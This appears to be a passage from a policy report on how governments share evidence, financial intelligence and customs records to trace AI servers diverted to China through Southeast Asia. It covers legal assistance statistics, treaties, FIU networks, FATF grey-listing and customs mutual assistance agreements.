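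Singapore's figures are newer and more detailed. FATF reports that complex requests take ten weeks on average, while simple ones, such as arranging for a witness to testify by video, can take as little as three days. Those times are short by international standards, but they presumably cover only the requests that Singapore completed. FATF's breakdown of all 988 requests received from 2020 to 2024 is less encouraging.

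| Year received | Requests | Executed | Closed or withdrawn | Declined | Pending or partly executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 189 | 112 | 61 | 3 | 13 |
| 2021 | 219 | 105 | 84 | 3 | 27 |
| 2022 | 183 | 63 | 46 | 6 | 68 |
| 2023 | 170 | 54 | 37 | 1 | 78 |
| 2024 | 227 | 47 | 25 | 0 | 155 |

Singapore executed 381 of the 988 requests in the table, or 39%, although FATF says in its key findings that the country executes a majority of the requests it receives. Even among requests from 2020, which had the most time to reach a result, the share is only 59%. FATF also says that 108 requests had been pending for more than two years because of clarifications. The same number were still open from 2020 to 2022, so about 18% of the requests from those three years had gone more than two years without a complete answer, though some may have produced part of the evidence.

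Requesting countries are partly responsible for this. Singapore closes a request if the country that sent it doesn't respond for six months, and closures and withdrawals make up about a quarter of the total. An American prosecutor who answers questions promptly should do better than the results in the table. But the odds of a much longer wait are too high for a prosecutor to plan a case around the ten-week average.

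Singapore's own requests do no better abroad. It sent 234 in the same five years, only two of which concerned smuggling. The receiving countries had executed 46% and refused none, but 42% were still pending, including 13 of the 50 sent in 2020. Singapore typically follows up on outstanding requests every two months, much as it did with the Justice Department over Super Micro.

There is less evidence on Malaysia, which holds the records Singapore needs to trace its 917 servers. FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) rates the country's international cooperation as moderately effective, one grade below Singapore's. It finds that Malaysia uses MLA more than before but still too little in most investigations, and it gives no response times. The Sun Malaysia reports that Malaysian authorities rely on joint operations and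 regional platforms against smuggling, but that the evaluators did not accept these as a replacement for MLA.

Malaysia has also complained about other countries. In an account of an asset recovery case published by APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, Malaysia lists late replies to MLA requests and heavy demands for documentation among the obstacles it faced.

### Treaties and dual criminality on the smuggling route

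Under a treaty, the other country must deal with a request and can refuse it only on grounds agreed in advance. Without one, prosecutors depend on goodwill or on a broader agreement such as the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, which covers serious offences by organised groups. The United States has different arrangements with different places that matter most for AI chips.

| Place | Legal assistance with the United States | Extradition to the United States |
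|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No general treaty; an agreement on drug trafficking signed in 2000 | 1931 treaty, inherited from Britain |
| Malaysia | Treaty in force since 2009 | Treaty in force since 1997 |
| Thailand | Treaty in force since 1993 | Treaty in force since 1991 |
| Taiwan | 2002 agreement between the two unofficial representative offices | No treaty |
| United Arab Emirates | Treaty signed in 2022, which needs US Senate approval to take effect | No treaty |
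| Hong Kong | Agreement in force from 2000, suspended in August 2020 | Agreement suspended in 2020 |

The United States has no general treaty with Singapore but can still ask it for help. Singapore assists countries without a treaty if they will do the same in return, and FATF names the United States among the countries that send it requests. Singapore and Malaysia can also ask each other for evidence under a 2004 treaty among Southeast Asian states. Hong Kong is the most damaging gap, because many of the documented shipments to China went through it and it suspended its agreement with Washington in a dispute over the territory's national security law.

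Even a treaty in force is of little use if the request fails the dual criminality test. A reviewing lawyer usually asks whether the same conduct would have been a crime in the requested country, such as Singapore or Thailand, not whether that country has American export controls. Courts could differ on how much to assume when applying this test. One might assume that the exporter broke an equivalent local licensing rule, while another might require that local law actually restrict the item.

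Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but it is a crime there to export an item on the country's own list of strategic goods without a permit, and lying to a supplier about the end user can be fraud, as in the current charges. American prosecutors are therefore more likely to get help if their request describes false paperwork than if it mentions only a missing US licence.

An older case shows how uncertain the outcome can be. In 2011 the United States sought the extradition of four people from Singapore, two over military antennas and two over radio modules that had gone to Iran. Singapore surrendered the two accused over the antennas, but its High Court released the other two after argument about whether their conduct was also an offence in Singapore. One of those released, Lim Yong Nam, faced an American court only because Indonesia arrested him in 2014 and later extradited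 him.

Malaysia has made the dual criminality test easier to pass for goods that cross its border, because moving American AI chips out of or through the country without a Malaysian permit also breaks Malaysian law. But a sale from one company in Johor to another with a Chinese parent can violate American rules without being an offence in Malaysia, unless somebody lied to get the servers.

Taiwan, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong all have their own controls on strategic or dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether a request passes depends on the item, the destination and what the exporter declared. Taiwan is probably the most promising of the four, since it licenses high-technology exports and has restricted sales to some Chinese chip companies. Hong Kong does not enforce other governments' unilateral sanctions.

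Evidence is hardest to get from China. The country has had a legal assistance agreement with the United States since 2001, but selling the chips there is not a crime, so the agreement is unlikely to produce a buyer's records. A 2018 Chinese law also forbids people and companies in the country to give evidence for foreign criminal cases without official approval.

Dual criminality should have been a much smaller problem for Singapore when it wanted Super Micro's documents, because deceiving a supplier is also fraud under American law.

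### Faster arrangements

The European Union has shown that governments can shorten the process if they trust each other's courts. Under the European Investigation Order, in use since 2017, a prosecutor sends a standard form directly to the authority in another member state. That authority has 30 days to decide whether to recognise the order and another 90 days to carry it out, with extensions for difficult cases. If evidence is about to disappear, the authority should decide within 24 hours, where practicable, on a provisional measure to preserve it.

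The European Investigation Order covers almost any kind of evidence, including bank records and searches of a warehouse. It drops the dual criminality check for a list of serious offences, which includes fraud but not export control violations as such. Denmark and Ireland do not take part. An order could help if smugglers sent servers through Rotterdam or Frankfurt, but a prosecutor in Singapore or Washington can't issue one. Even inside the EU, the ordinary deadlines add up to about four months.

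The EU's newer e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets a prosecutor or judge order electronic data directly from a service provider in another member state, mostly without involving that state's government. The provider must hand over the data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. For the most sensitive data, the provider's home authorities usually receive a notice and can object.

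It covers only data held by service providers, such as email, messaging and cloud storage companies, and it excludes financial services. An investigator could use it to get a broker's emails or the invoices in the broker's cloud account. It does not cover customs declarations, bank records held by the banks themselves, or a physical server in a warehouse.

The United States has a similar arrangement under the CLOUD Act, passed in 2018. A partner country can send its order straight to an American provider, and American investigators can send theirs straight to providers in the partner country. No such agreement was in force when the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did its audit. The United Kingdom has had one since 2022 and Australia since 2024, but none of the places in the treaty table has one.

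These agreements also cover only electronic data held by service providers, and the partner country may not use them to target Americans or anyone in the United States. If Singapore had had an agreement, it still could not have used it to get sales records from Super Micro, an American manufacturer.

Another part of the CLOUD Act, more useful to American investigators, requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. If a Malaysian reseller arranged a diversion through an American email service, US prosecutors can get a warrant for the messages without asking Malaysia. This power largely does not reach messages that smugglers send on Chinese apps.

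Joint investigation teams are the most flexible option. Prosecutors and police from several countries sign an agreement for one case and can then share what they find without a new request for every document. The UN convention against organised crime provides for such teams outside the EU, and Malaysia has worked in one, the Dutch-led investigation into the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. A team from Singapore, Malaysia and the United States could have compared Super Micro's serial numbers with Malaysian export declarations as they came in.

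| Arrangement | Who can use it | Time limit | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Investigation Order | EU states except Denmark and Ireland | 30 days to decide, then 90 days to carry out | Almost all kinds of evidence |
| E-evidence production order | EU states except Denmark | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Only electronic data held by service providers |
| CLOUD Act agreement | The United States with the United Kingdom or Australia | Depends on the order and the provider | Only electronic data held by service providers |
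| Joint investigation team | Any countries that agree to form one | None | Any evidence its members can lawfully collect |

A joint investigation team takes time to negotiate, however, and each member has to want to pursue the case. To form one, the American prosecutors who were still keeping the Super Micro investigation secret in July 2025 would have had to reveal it to two foreign governments. Teams make the most sense for investigating a syndicate that ships repeatedly, such as the one Malaysian customs suspects is behind the shipments it seized at airports.

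### Trials, forfeiture and the next flight

Some evidence in a chip case still has to come through MLA, even though it is slow. For example, Singapore would probably need Malaysian paperwork to prove in court that a stated destination was false. Testimony can be easier to get. An engineer at a server builder could confirm by video that certain serial numbers belonged to a certain order. Singapore has provided this kind of help in three days.

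Extradition has its own procedure and often its own treaty, although the same central authority usually handles it. Singapore received 21 ordinary extradition requests between 2020 and 2024 and executed 43% of them. The process typically took about three months, but one contested case lasted nearly two years. Singapore and Malaysia have a quicker system, in which the police of one country ask the police of the other to have a local court endorse an arrest warrant. Malaysia could therefore get a suspect back from Singapore more easily than the United States could.

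Forfeiture is even slower. In one case described by FATF, Singapore received a request in January 2020 to enforce a foreign confiscation order for more than $500,000, and returned the money in July 2024. Most of that time was spent trying to notify a defendant whom nobody could find. Unlike money, AI servers lose much of their value during such a delay. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the share of quarterly sales that a batch of servers represents would fall to about one-sixtieth of its original level over four and a half years. A 2024 amendment lets Singapore hand over confiscated items instead of only the proceeds of selling them, but selling AI servers early would often make more sense.

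Mutual legal assistance doesn't help much while the servers are waiting for a flight. Even three days is too long if the plane leaves tomorrow, and investigators may not yet know which company or bank to name in a request. If the answer from Singapore shows that the servers went to Malaysia, prosecutors have to start again there, and two complex requests at Singapore's average speed would take 20 weeks. Singapore has also declined some extradition requests because the fugitive was only passing through and the authorities did not have enough time to act.

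The country where the servers are has to use its own powers to stop a shipment, as Malaysian customs did at Kuala Lumpur airport. A foreign tip can prompt this. When Singapore gets an MLA request about money in a bank account, its police check whether they have grounds to suspect an offence under Singapore law. If they do, they can freeze the account without waiting for the court order that MLA requires. The police opened 27 money laundering investigations this way between 2020 and 2024. They could presumably do the same with a warehouse full of servers if they suspected fraud or an unlicensed export. They would need the tip before the servers left, so it would have to come faster than a formal request.

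## Networks of financial intelligence units

Some tips that could stop a shipment come from banks, because someone usually has to pay for the servers before they ship. Nearly every country has a financial intelligence unit (FIU), a national office that receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and shares its analysis with foreign counterparts. One FIU can ask another for information without going through a central authority or a court, so it usually gets an answer sooner than a prosecutor would. The answer is normally intelligence rather than evidence, and because it concerns money, investigators still have to connect it to the servers.

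### From a bank's report to a lead abroad

Suppose a six-month-old trading company in Singapore receives $12 million from a company in Hong Kong and pays almost all of it to a server distributor the same day. The trading company's bank doesn't know where the servers will go, but it knows that its customer has never traded in electronics and is spending another company's money. It therefore files a suspicious transaction report with Singapore's financial intelligence unit, which is part of the police.

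An analyst there looks up the company, its directors and the Hong Kong payer in earlier reports, the company register and other government records. If the payer still looks like a front, the analyst can ask Hong Kong's FIU who controls the account. The analyst can also share the information, without being asked, with the American FIU, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), in case American investigators already know the payer. Either message would go over the Egmont Secure Web, the encrypted network of the Egmont Group, an association through which most of the world's FIUs cooperate.

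The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), which bind its members, say that a request should describe the case, its link to the other country and the purpose of the information, and ask for no more than is necessary. The *International Co-operation on Money Laundering Detection, Investigation, and Prosecution Handbook* (2025), published jointly by FATF, the Egmont Group, INTERPOL and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, says that a vague request can look like a speculative search for information and be given low priority.

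The guide recommends replying in two stages. Hong Kong's FIU would first send whatever its own databases contain, which might be enough for the analyst in Singapore to drop the case or narrow the question. It would then approach banks and other agencies for the rest. How much an FIU can get depends on local law. Some FIUs send foreign colleagues full bank statements and the IP addresses a customer logged in from. Others can't ask a bank for information unless a bank has already reported the case or the foreign country makes a formal request for legal assistance.

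Singapore's FIU may use the reply only for the agreed purpose, and needs Hong Kong's consent before giving it to another agency or using it in court. An FIU that wants to pass information on should name the recipients in its request, because the Egmont Group lets it assume consent for those agencies unless the other FIU explicitly refuses. A refusal needs a reason, such as harm to a criminal investigation.

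One reason an FIU may withhold consent is that the proposed use falls outside its own money laundering rules, which could cause difficulty in a chip case. Giving the reply to detectives investigating fraud should be acceptable. But giving it to BIS to blacklist a reseller is an administrative use under another country's export law, and Hong Kong, which does not enforce such laws, could reasonably refuse.

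Even with consent to use the reply in court, prosecutors will often need certified bank records, which they have to request through mutual legal assistance. But they now know which bank and account to name, and this removes some of the questions that hold up formal requests. The FATF, Egmont Group, INTERPOL and UNODC handbook describes a fraud case in which Indonesia's FIU exchanged information directly with Dutch investigators in early 2025, with help from a Dutch police attaché in Indonesia. The Dutch could then aim their formal request at the right targets, and they quickly got substantial results.

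FIUs take leaks seriously, because a suspect who hears about an inquiry can empty the account. The Egmont Group suspended Colombia from the secure network after an unauthorised disclosure of information that another member had supplied, according to AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group issues statement on FIU Colombia*. Investigators in other countries also lose their usual route to Colombian bank data during such a suspension.

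### Membership, traffic and response times

The Egmont Group grew from 13 FIUs in 1995 to 186 by July 2026, according to its *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs' Statement* (2026). Its members include the FIUs of Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong, so it covers more of the smuggling route than legal assistance treaties do. Hong Kong's FIU, for example, remained a member after Hong Kong suspended its legal assistance agreement with Washington, although it can still refuse individual requests. Mainland China, where most final users are, does not have an FIU in the group.

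Egmont Group members sent each other 22,625 requests for information in 2024 and received 22.6 million suspicious transaction reports, according to the group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026). That is about one foreign request for every thousand reports. A single request can cover more than 50 people or companies, so the ratio understates the number of foreign leads, but the great majority of reports are probably never shared outside the country where a bank filed them.

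Members also made 106,736 spontaneous disclosures to foreign FIUs and other foreign authorities, nearly five for every request. This is encouraging for chip tracing, where the agency that needs a record often doesn't know it exists, just as Singapore at first didn't know about the American inquiry into Megaspeed. But the count doesn't show how useful the disclosures were. Some authorities complain that foreign colleagues forward information with no analysis or no clear link between the money and a crime.

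The Egmont standard for response times is undemanding. It encourages an FIU to send at least an interim, partial or negative reply within 30 business days, or about six weeks, and an FIU could meet it by replying that its search is still under way. For an urgent request, the receiving FIU should make its "best efforts" to meet the deadline proposed by the requesting FIU, which has to justify the urgency and arrange consent in advance.

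Actual response times are harder to establish. The handbook, which draws on replies from 106 jurisdictions, concludes that exchanges can take days, weeks or months, while the money moves in seconds or minutes. The operating figures in Egmont's annual report cover the volume of exchanges but not their speed, so they don't show how many members meet the 30-day standard. Singapore's ten-week average for complex legal assistance requests is therefore firmer than any figure available for FIUs, although the FIU channel is almost certainly faster.

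Part of the delay is clerical. In its 2024 *Request for Proposals* for a new matching system, the Egmont Group described the existing exchange as mostly manual, through email. An analyst who doesn't know which country has information on a company may have to write to several FIUs, each of which must search its files and reply, often with nothing to report.

### The European Union's faster network

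FIUs in the European Union use a separate system called FIU.net. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is becoming its host, according to Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026). Each FIU keeps its records on its own server rather than in a central database, and can let the others search them in disguised form.

The system disguises names by hashing them, which means each FIU runs the names in its records through a mathematical function that turns each one into a code of fixed length. The same name always produces the same code, but nobody can easily work backwards from the code to the name. Suppose the Dutch FIU wants to know whether any of the other 26 countries has come across a server reseller it suspects. The system compares the reseller's code with theirs. If it matches one from Germany, the Dutch FIU gets a hit and can send Germany an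 ordinary request. If there is no match, neither FIU sees the other's names.

Hashing has weaknesses that matter for shell companies. In its simplest form it matches only identical text, so the same company name written with "Limited" and with "Ltd" produces unrelated codes. A system can standardise names first or accept near matches, though the latter produces false hits. Unless the codes depended on a secret key, someone who obtained them could hash every name in a public company register and see which ones matched. Serial numbers would be easier to match than names because each has only one correct spelling, but a secret key would be even more important for them because they follow patterns that an outsider could guess.

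EU law will also impose much tighter deadlines. Under Directive 2024/1640 (European Union, 2024), an FIU has five working days to answer an ordinary request if it already has the information or can look it up directly, and ten in exceptional cases. The deadline for an urgent request is one working day, which the FIU can extend to three if meeting it would be a disproportionate burden. Member states have until July 2027 to put these rules into national law, so there is no record yet of how well FIUs keep to them.

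The short deadlines apply only to information the FIU can easily get. If a bank holds the information, the FIU has to request it, and a companion regulation by the European Union (2024) gives the bank five working days to respond. The FIU can cut this to less than 24 hours in a justified urgent case. A diligent FIU could therefore get an account holder's name from a bank and send it abroad within about two days, which is only just fast enough to intercept servers waiting for a flight.

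AMLA's *Final Report Draft Implementing Technical Standards* (2026) is meant to remove another source of delay. At present, FIUs request consent each time they want to pass information on. AMLA drafted standard forms for the European Commission to adopt, and these have the broadest consent already selected. Unless the sender chooses otherwise, the recipient may give the information to any competent authority in its own country, including the police. A sender that forbids all onward sharing should normally explain why.

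AMLA considered the opposite default, under which information would stay inside the receiving FIU unless the sender agreed to more. It accepted that this would be more secure but rejected it because most senders would have to change the setting and recipients would keep sending follow-up questions. The drafters of a chip-tracing agreement would face the same choice. A broad default is reasonable between governments that trust each other's agencies. The United States and Malaysia would find it harder to agree on one, because a Malaysian customs record given freely to BIS could lead to sanctions on a Malaysian company that had broken no Malaysian law.

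The forms also cover nearly automatic sharing. If a bank's report meets set criteria linking it to another member state, the FIU must promptly send the key facts to that state, before its own analysts have worked on the case and without expecting a reply. This saves weeks, but the recipient gets more reports that turn out not to be useful. FIUs have until July 2028 to connect their computer systems so that the data goes straight into the right fields instead of arriving as attachments.

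The Egmont Group wants similar matching worldwide. As of its latest annual report, it was still developing a voluntary system for this, in which only disguised data would leave each country. Its next multi-year plan could require members to exchange information more systematically, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*.

### Freezing money before there is proof

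Governments move much faster when a victim has just sent money to a fraudster. They ask a bank to hold the money based on little more than the victim's word and the details of the transfer, and investigate afterwards. If the complaint turns out to be wrong, the bank can release the money.

Inside the United States, a team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) asks banks to freeze accounts that received money from suspected fraud. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes the steps. The team checks that the complaint meets its criteria, then sends the transaction details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. After the bank replies, the team brings in the local FBI office. The request doesn't need approval from a court or prosecutor, and the bank's contact already knows how to handle it.

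When money has gone abroad, FinCEN's Rapid Response Program passes the details from American investigators to the receiving country's FIU, which can use its own powers over the bank. INTERPOL has a parallel system for police called I-GRIP (Global Rapid Intervention of Payments).

| Programme | Route of the request | Time window | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI kill chain | FBI team to the receiving bank, or through FinCEN and others for transfers abroad | For transfers abroad, generally within 72 hours of the payment | $679 million frozen in 2025, out of $1.16 billion in 3,900 incidents |
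| FinCEN Rapid Response Program | US investigators to FinCEN to the foreign FIU | Best odds within 72 hours | More than $1.1 billion recovered by early 2022, by FinCEN's count |
| INTERPOL I-GRIP | Police in one country to police in another, who alert the FIU or bank | No fixed limit | $39.3 million of $42.3 million stopped overnight in one 2024 case |

The FBI reported a success rate of 58% for 2025, according to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site citing IC3's annual report. That is down from 71% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, while the sums have grown. Thieves may be moving money on faster. The rate covers only incidents that the team took on, and leaves out victims who noticed too late or never complained.

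In the I-GRIP case, a Singapore company sent money to an account in Timor-Leste after a fraudster posed as one of its suppliers. According to INTERPOL's August 2024 announcement, the company paid on 19 July and discovered the fraud four days later, outside the 72-hour window that the American programmes look for. Singapore's request worked within one night, and most of the money was still in the account, but the account might have been empty if the thieves had moved faster.

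These programmes succeed partly because their requests are simple. An I-GRIP message contains the date, the amount, the account numbers and the names of the banks, which is all the recipient needs to act. An equivalent message about servers would give the air waybill number, the flight, the number of crates and the reason for suspicion, and ask customs to hold the cargo for 72 hours. Malaysian customs has shown it can hold servers at an airport when it finds them itself.

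However, fraud victims report the crime because they want their money back, whereas in a chip diversion the distributor has been paid in full and has no reason to complain. The first warning therefore has to come from a bank, a competitor, an informant or an official who compares records. Holding chips by mistake also does more harm than freezing money by mistake. A bank can return the money after three days with little harm done, but a data centre that has booked engineers and power for its new servers could lose a good deal from the same delay. Governments could limit the harm by compensating lawful owners or capping the length of a hold.

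An FIU might also stop the purchase. Of the 139 FIUs that answered a survey for the Egmont Group's annual report, 97 could suspend a transaction and 58 could freeze funds or other assets. If a distributor ships only after payment, suspending the payment keeps the servers in its warehouse. This would be the easiest point in the chain to intervene, because nobody would have to find the hardware. But the FIU would need grounds for suspicion under its own law, and buying servers is usually legal.

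### Making countries answer

All of this assumes the other country wants to help. The Egmont Group can investigate complaints against its members, and during 2024–2025 it found two FIUs in breach of its requirements. It did not name them, and its next step was to agree on plans to fix the problems. FATF applies stronger pressure.

FATF and its regional partners send teams of officials from other countries to assess each government against common standards. One of the 11 results they grade is how well the country cooperates internationally. To assess this, they ask other governments about their experience of working with the country, which is how complaints about Singapore's many clarifying questions came to be in its evaluation. A country with poor enough grades normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF can put it on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually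 called the grey list, and agree an action plan with it. FATF removes the country from the list after checking, usually with a visit, that it has carried out the plan.

Some FATF plans deal directly with international cooperation. FATF listed the United Arab Emirates, a trading hub that matters for AI chips, in March 2022. The country's plan included a sustained increase in the legal assistance requests it sent to other countries. FATF took the UAE off the list in February 2024. Some of the GPU shipments that C4ADS identified passed through Vietnam, which joined the list in June 2023 with a plan that includes better international cooperation.

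Many banks apply extra checks to every customer in a grey-listed country, although FATF does not tell them to, and these checks create most of the pressure. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used data on international bank messages and found a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent.

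*Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017), however, found that listing had no significant average effect on international bank flows. The disagreement is hard to settle because countries with weak institutions are more likely to be listed and would probably attract less foreign money anyway. An estimate therefore depends on how well researchers work out what would have happened without listing. The IMF figure is large enough to deserve some suspicion, but governments clearly behave as if listing were expensive.

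There is better evidence that the threat changes laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in line with FATF's standards. None of these studies measured whether listed countries then answered foreign requests faster. A country can quickly pass a law to satisfy assessors but leave the office that answers those requests understaffed for years.

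Critics object that the list has mostly affected poorer countries, although a great deal of dirty money passes through rich ones, and that banks that cut off a whole country also cut off charities and families who depend on money from abroad. FATF responded in part in October 2024 by deciding to concentrate on countries with larger financial sectors and to give the least developed countries two years to improve instead of one. A more basic criticism is that the entire system achieves little. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?*, estimated that it recovers less than 0.1% of criminal money. This figure depends on guesses about the total, but even if it were ten times too low, the share would still be below 1%.

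The main difficulty for chips is that FATF's standards don't cover American export controls, so a government could ignore every question about Nvidia servers and still be rated well. FATF requires countries to make serious offences such as fraud, forgery and smuggling the basis for money laundering charges, but it doesn't name export control violations. Its rules on weapons proliferation concern sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council, and FATF reported in 2025 that only 16% of assessed countries were substantially or highly effective even in that area.

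A separate grey list for chip diversion would need a standard that most of the relevant countries accept and assessors they trust. The United States can already penalise countries that "tolerate evasion" under its November 2026 rule, but it judges them alone, by its own law and with its own companies' interests at stake. Countries take FATF's lists seriously partly because those being assessed also help to write the standards and assess each other. China, a FATF member, would presumably block any attempt to add American chip controls to the standards.

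### What bank reports can reveal about chips

The United States has tried to bring export controls into its own part of the FIU system. In June 2022, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to watch for payments linked to evasion of export controls on Russia and to include the key term "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" in their reports. In November 2023, they added "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" for evasion elsewhere, the term a bank would use for AI servers going to China. Without a key term, an investigator would have to search millions of reports for company names or words like "server".

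The published results mostly concern Russia. FinCEN counted 333 reports on suspected evasion of export controls on Russia between June 2022 and July 2023, covering nearly $1 billion of transactions, or about $3 million per report. BIS officials have said such reports helped start and advance investigations. This is some evidence that the reports are useful, but the count doesn't show how many led to a seizure or a charge, or how many of those cases BIS would have found anyway. Comparable figures for the global term, which would be the relevant ones for chips, do not appear to be public.

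Payment records are most useful for exposing shell buyers. In November 2025, the US Justice Department charged four people over an alleged scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, with charges that included money laundering. It alleged that they bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never handled any property, and received more than $3.89 million in transfers from China. A supplier might miss the problem if the order form looked professional, but the company's bank could see a supposed estate agent receiving money from China and paying for computer hardware.

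Bank records can also connect buyers that look unrelated. Three companies in Johor might have different directors and addresses but get their money from the same account in Hong Kong, or log in to their bank accounts from the same internet address. None of the server builders could see this, since each knows only its own customers. In the Singapore prosecution, payment records should show who funded Superphi and NJ Global Financial, the companies that allegedly acquired the 917 servers.

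Payments may also alert FIUs to a sale before customs records do. A buyer of servers often pays a deposit weeks or months before delivery, while a customs declaration exists only when the goods are about to move. But FIUs can easily lose this head start. An American bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it detects something suspicious, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. If FinCEN then sends a request abroad and the other FIU takes the full 30 business days, more than ten weeks will have passed, not counting analysis. The servers could have been delivered and resold by then. FIUs have a better chance of acting in time if the bank calls investigators immediately and FinCEN sends a spontaneous disclosure.

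The legal definition of money laundering can also limit what FIUs do. Laundering normally means handling the proceeds of a crime, but a Chinese technology company may pay for smuggled servers with money it earned legally. American law covers some of these cases, because sending even legally earned money into or out of the United States to promote certain crimes also counts as laundering. Many other countries require criminal proceeds, so their FIUs may have little basis for acting until somebody has lied to a supplier or profited from an illegal resale.

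Payment records don't show where a server is. A transfer marked "IT equipment" could pay for restricted Nvidia servers or for office laptops, and it looks the same whether the goods go to a data centre in Johor or to the airport. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the invoice and probably the shipping papers. Comparing payments with trade data can narrow the search, but that requires cooperation from customs.

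Payment records almost never include serial numbers, but loan files can, as they did for the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai. Banks and leasing companies outside China also finance AI servers, and their files should list serial numbers too. An FIU with the power to request those files could check whether machines that a borrower still claims to own have appeared elsewhere. Only some FIUs have that power, and the most revealing files may be in mainland China, which is outside the Egmont network.

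Careful smugglers can also avoid making a suspicious payment. Suppose a buyer in Shenzhen owes $5 million for servers in Malaysia. The buyer pays the equivalent in yuan to a broker's partner in Shenzhen, and the broker pays the Malaysian seller $5 million from a local business. The debts cancel out and no money crosses a border. Each bank sees a domestic payment between two companies, so neither has a reason to file a report. The servers still have to leave Malaysia, so the export declaration and the air waybill may be the only official records of the shipment.

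## Customs agreements and the exchange of shipment declarations

Customs services receive export declarations, which bank records can't replace, and are usually the only agencies that can stop a shipment before it flies out. They share much of their information through customs mutual assistance agreements (CMAAs), under which two customs administrations exchange information and help each other investigate. An officer can ask a foreign colleague for information directly, without going through a prosecutor or judge, and a court may still accept the answer as evidence. Some customs services also send each other declarations automatically. None of the large automatic exchanges covers the whole route from Taiwan through Southeast Asia to China, so officers tracing shipments on that route mostly still have to know what information to request.

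### What a customs agreement allows

The World Customs Organization (WCO), to which nearly every country's customs service belongs, adopted a model agreement in 1967. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) bases its agreements on that model and tailors each one to the partner, according to the WCO's *Customs Mutual Assistance Agreements (CMAA)* (2014). The US–Philippines customs agreement (2000) is a good example of their contents, although it may not be in force.

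Suppose CBP learns that a trading company in Manila bought ten restricted servers from California and has booked them on tomorrow's flight to Hong Kong. A CBP official can telephone a designated counterpart at the Philippine Bureau of Customs, because the agreement allows oral requests in urgent cases if written confirmation follows promptly. The confirmation must state the reason for the request, the type of proceedings, the legal elements of the case and the names of the parties, if known.

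U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can ask whether the servers entered the Philippines lawfully and under which customs procedure. It can also request shipping documents that show their value and destination, an inspection of the warehouse, or an interview with a suspect. The Philippines should let American officers attend the inspection or interview "to the fullest extent possible". The two customs services also promise to help each other seize or freeze goods, as far as their laws permit.

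There is no deadline for an answer, but if the Philippines can't comply, it has to tell CBP promptly and explain why. If the Justice Department had been under a similar duty, Singapore would at least have known whether to keep waiting for Super Micro's records.

CBP can use the answer as both intelligence and evidence, which is more than an FIU normally could do with it. CBP can use the material in court or in administrative proceedings without asking again, and Philippine customs can supply authenticated copies and send an officer to testify. The agreement has no dual criminality test either, but the Philippines can refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty, security, public policy or other important national interests, or that conflicts with its own law. It can also postpone an answer that would interfere with an investigation.

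BIS can use shared customs information less freely than CBP can, because the country that supplies it must approve in writing any use by other authorities or for other purposes. CBP would presumably need that approval before BIS could use a Philippine declaration to blacklist a reseller.

The wording also fits chip diversion badly, because the drafters were mainly thinking of goods smuggled into the country that asks for help. Each service agrees to watch goods that may be moving illegally towards the other's territory, and to volunteer information about activities that may lead to offences there. The first commitment is poorly suited to servers flown from Manila to Hong Kong, because they are moving away from the United States.

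CBP could reply that the offence involving the ten servers from California began with a false statement in an American export filing. If the servers had come straight from Taiwan, there would be no such filing, and Philippine customs could reasonably doubt that anyone had broken an American customs law. CBP would have a better chance if it asked for surveillance of a person, because the agreement covers anyone CBP suspects of a customs offence, wherever the goods are going.

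### Which countries have agreements

The United States has customs agreements with more countries on the smuggling route than it has legal assistance treaties with. ICE's *DHS, Malaysia sign memorandum of cooperation enhancing customs information-sharing* reports that it signed one with Malaysia on 9 December 2014, on behalf of CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which investigates customs crime. It had signed one with Singapore eight days earlier, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Customs* (2015). Singapore then included that agreement in its domestic trade law through its *Regulation of Imports and Exports (Prescribed Agreements) Regulations* (2003).

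The U.S. customs agreement with Vietnam took effect in May 2020 (U.S. Department of State, *Law enforcement*, 2020). The United States also has one with Taiwan, through their unofficial representative offices. It signed one with China in 1999 that took effect in 2003, though Chinese customs has little reason to help enforce controls aimed at China. The arrangement with Hong Kong is not binding, and the United States does not appear to have one with Thailand or the United Arab Emirates.

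Each of these agreements is between two countries, so tracing chips along a long route can require many of them. The United States, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Hong Kong form 15 pairs, so they would need 15 agreements for each to be able to request information from all the others. The WCO's *International Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Customs Matters* (2003) would have let many countries join a single agreement, but it is not in force.

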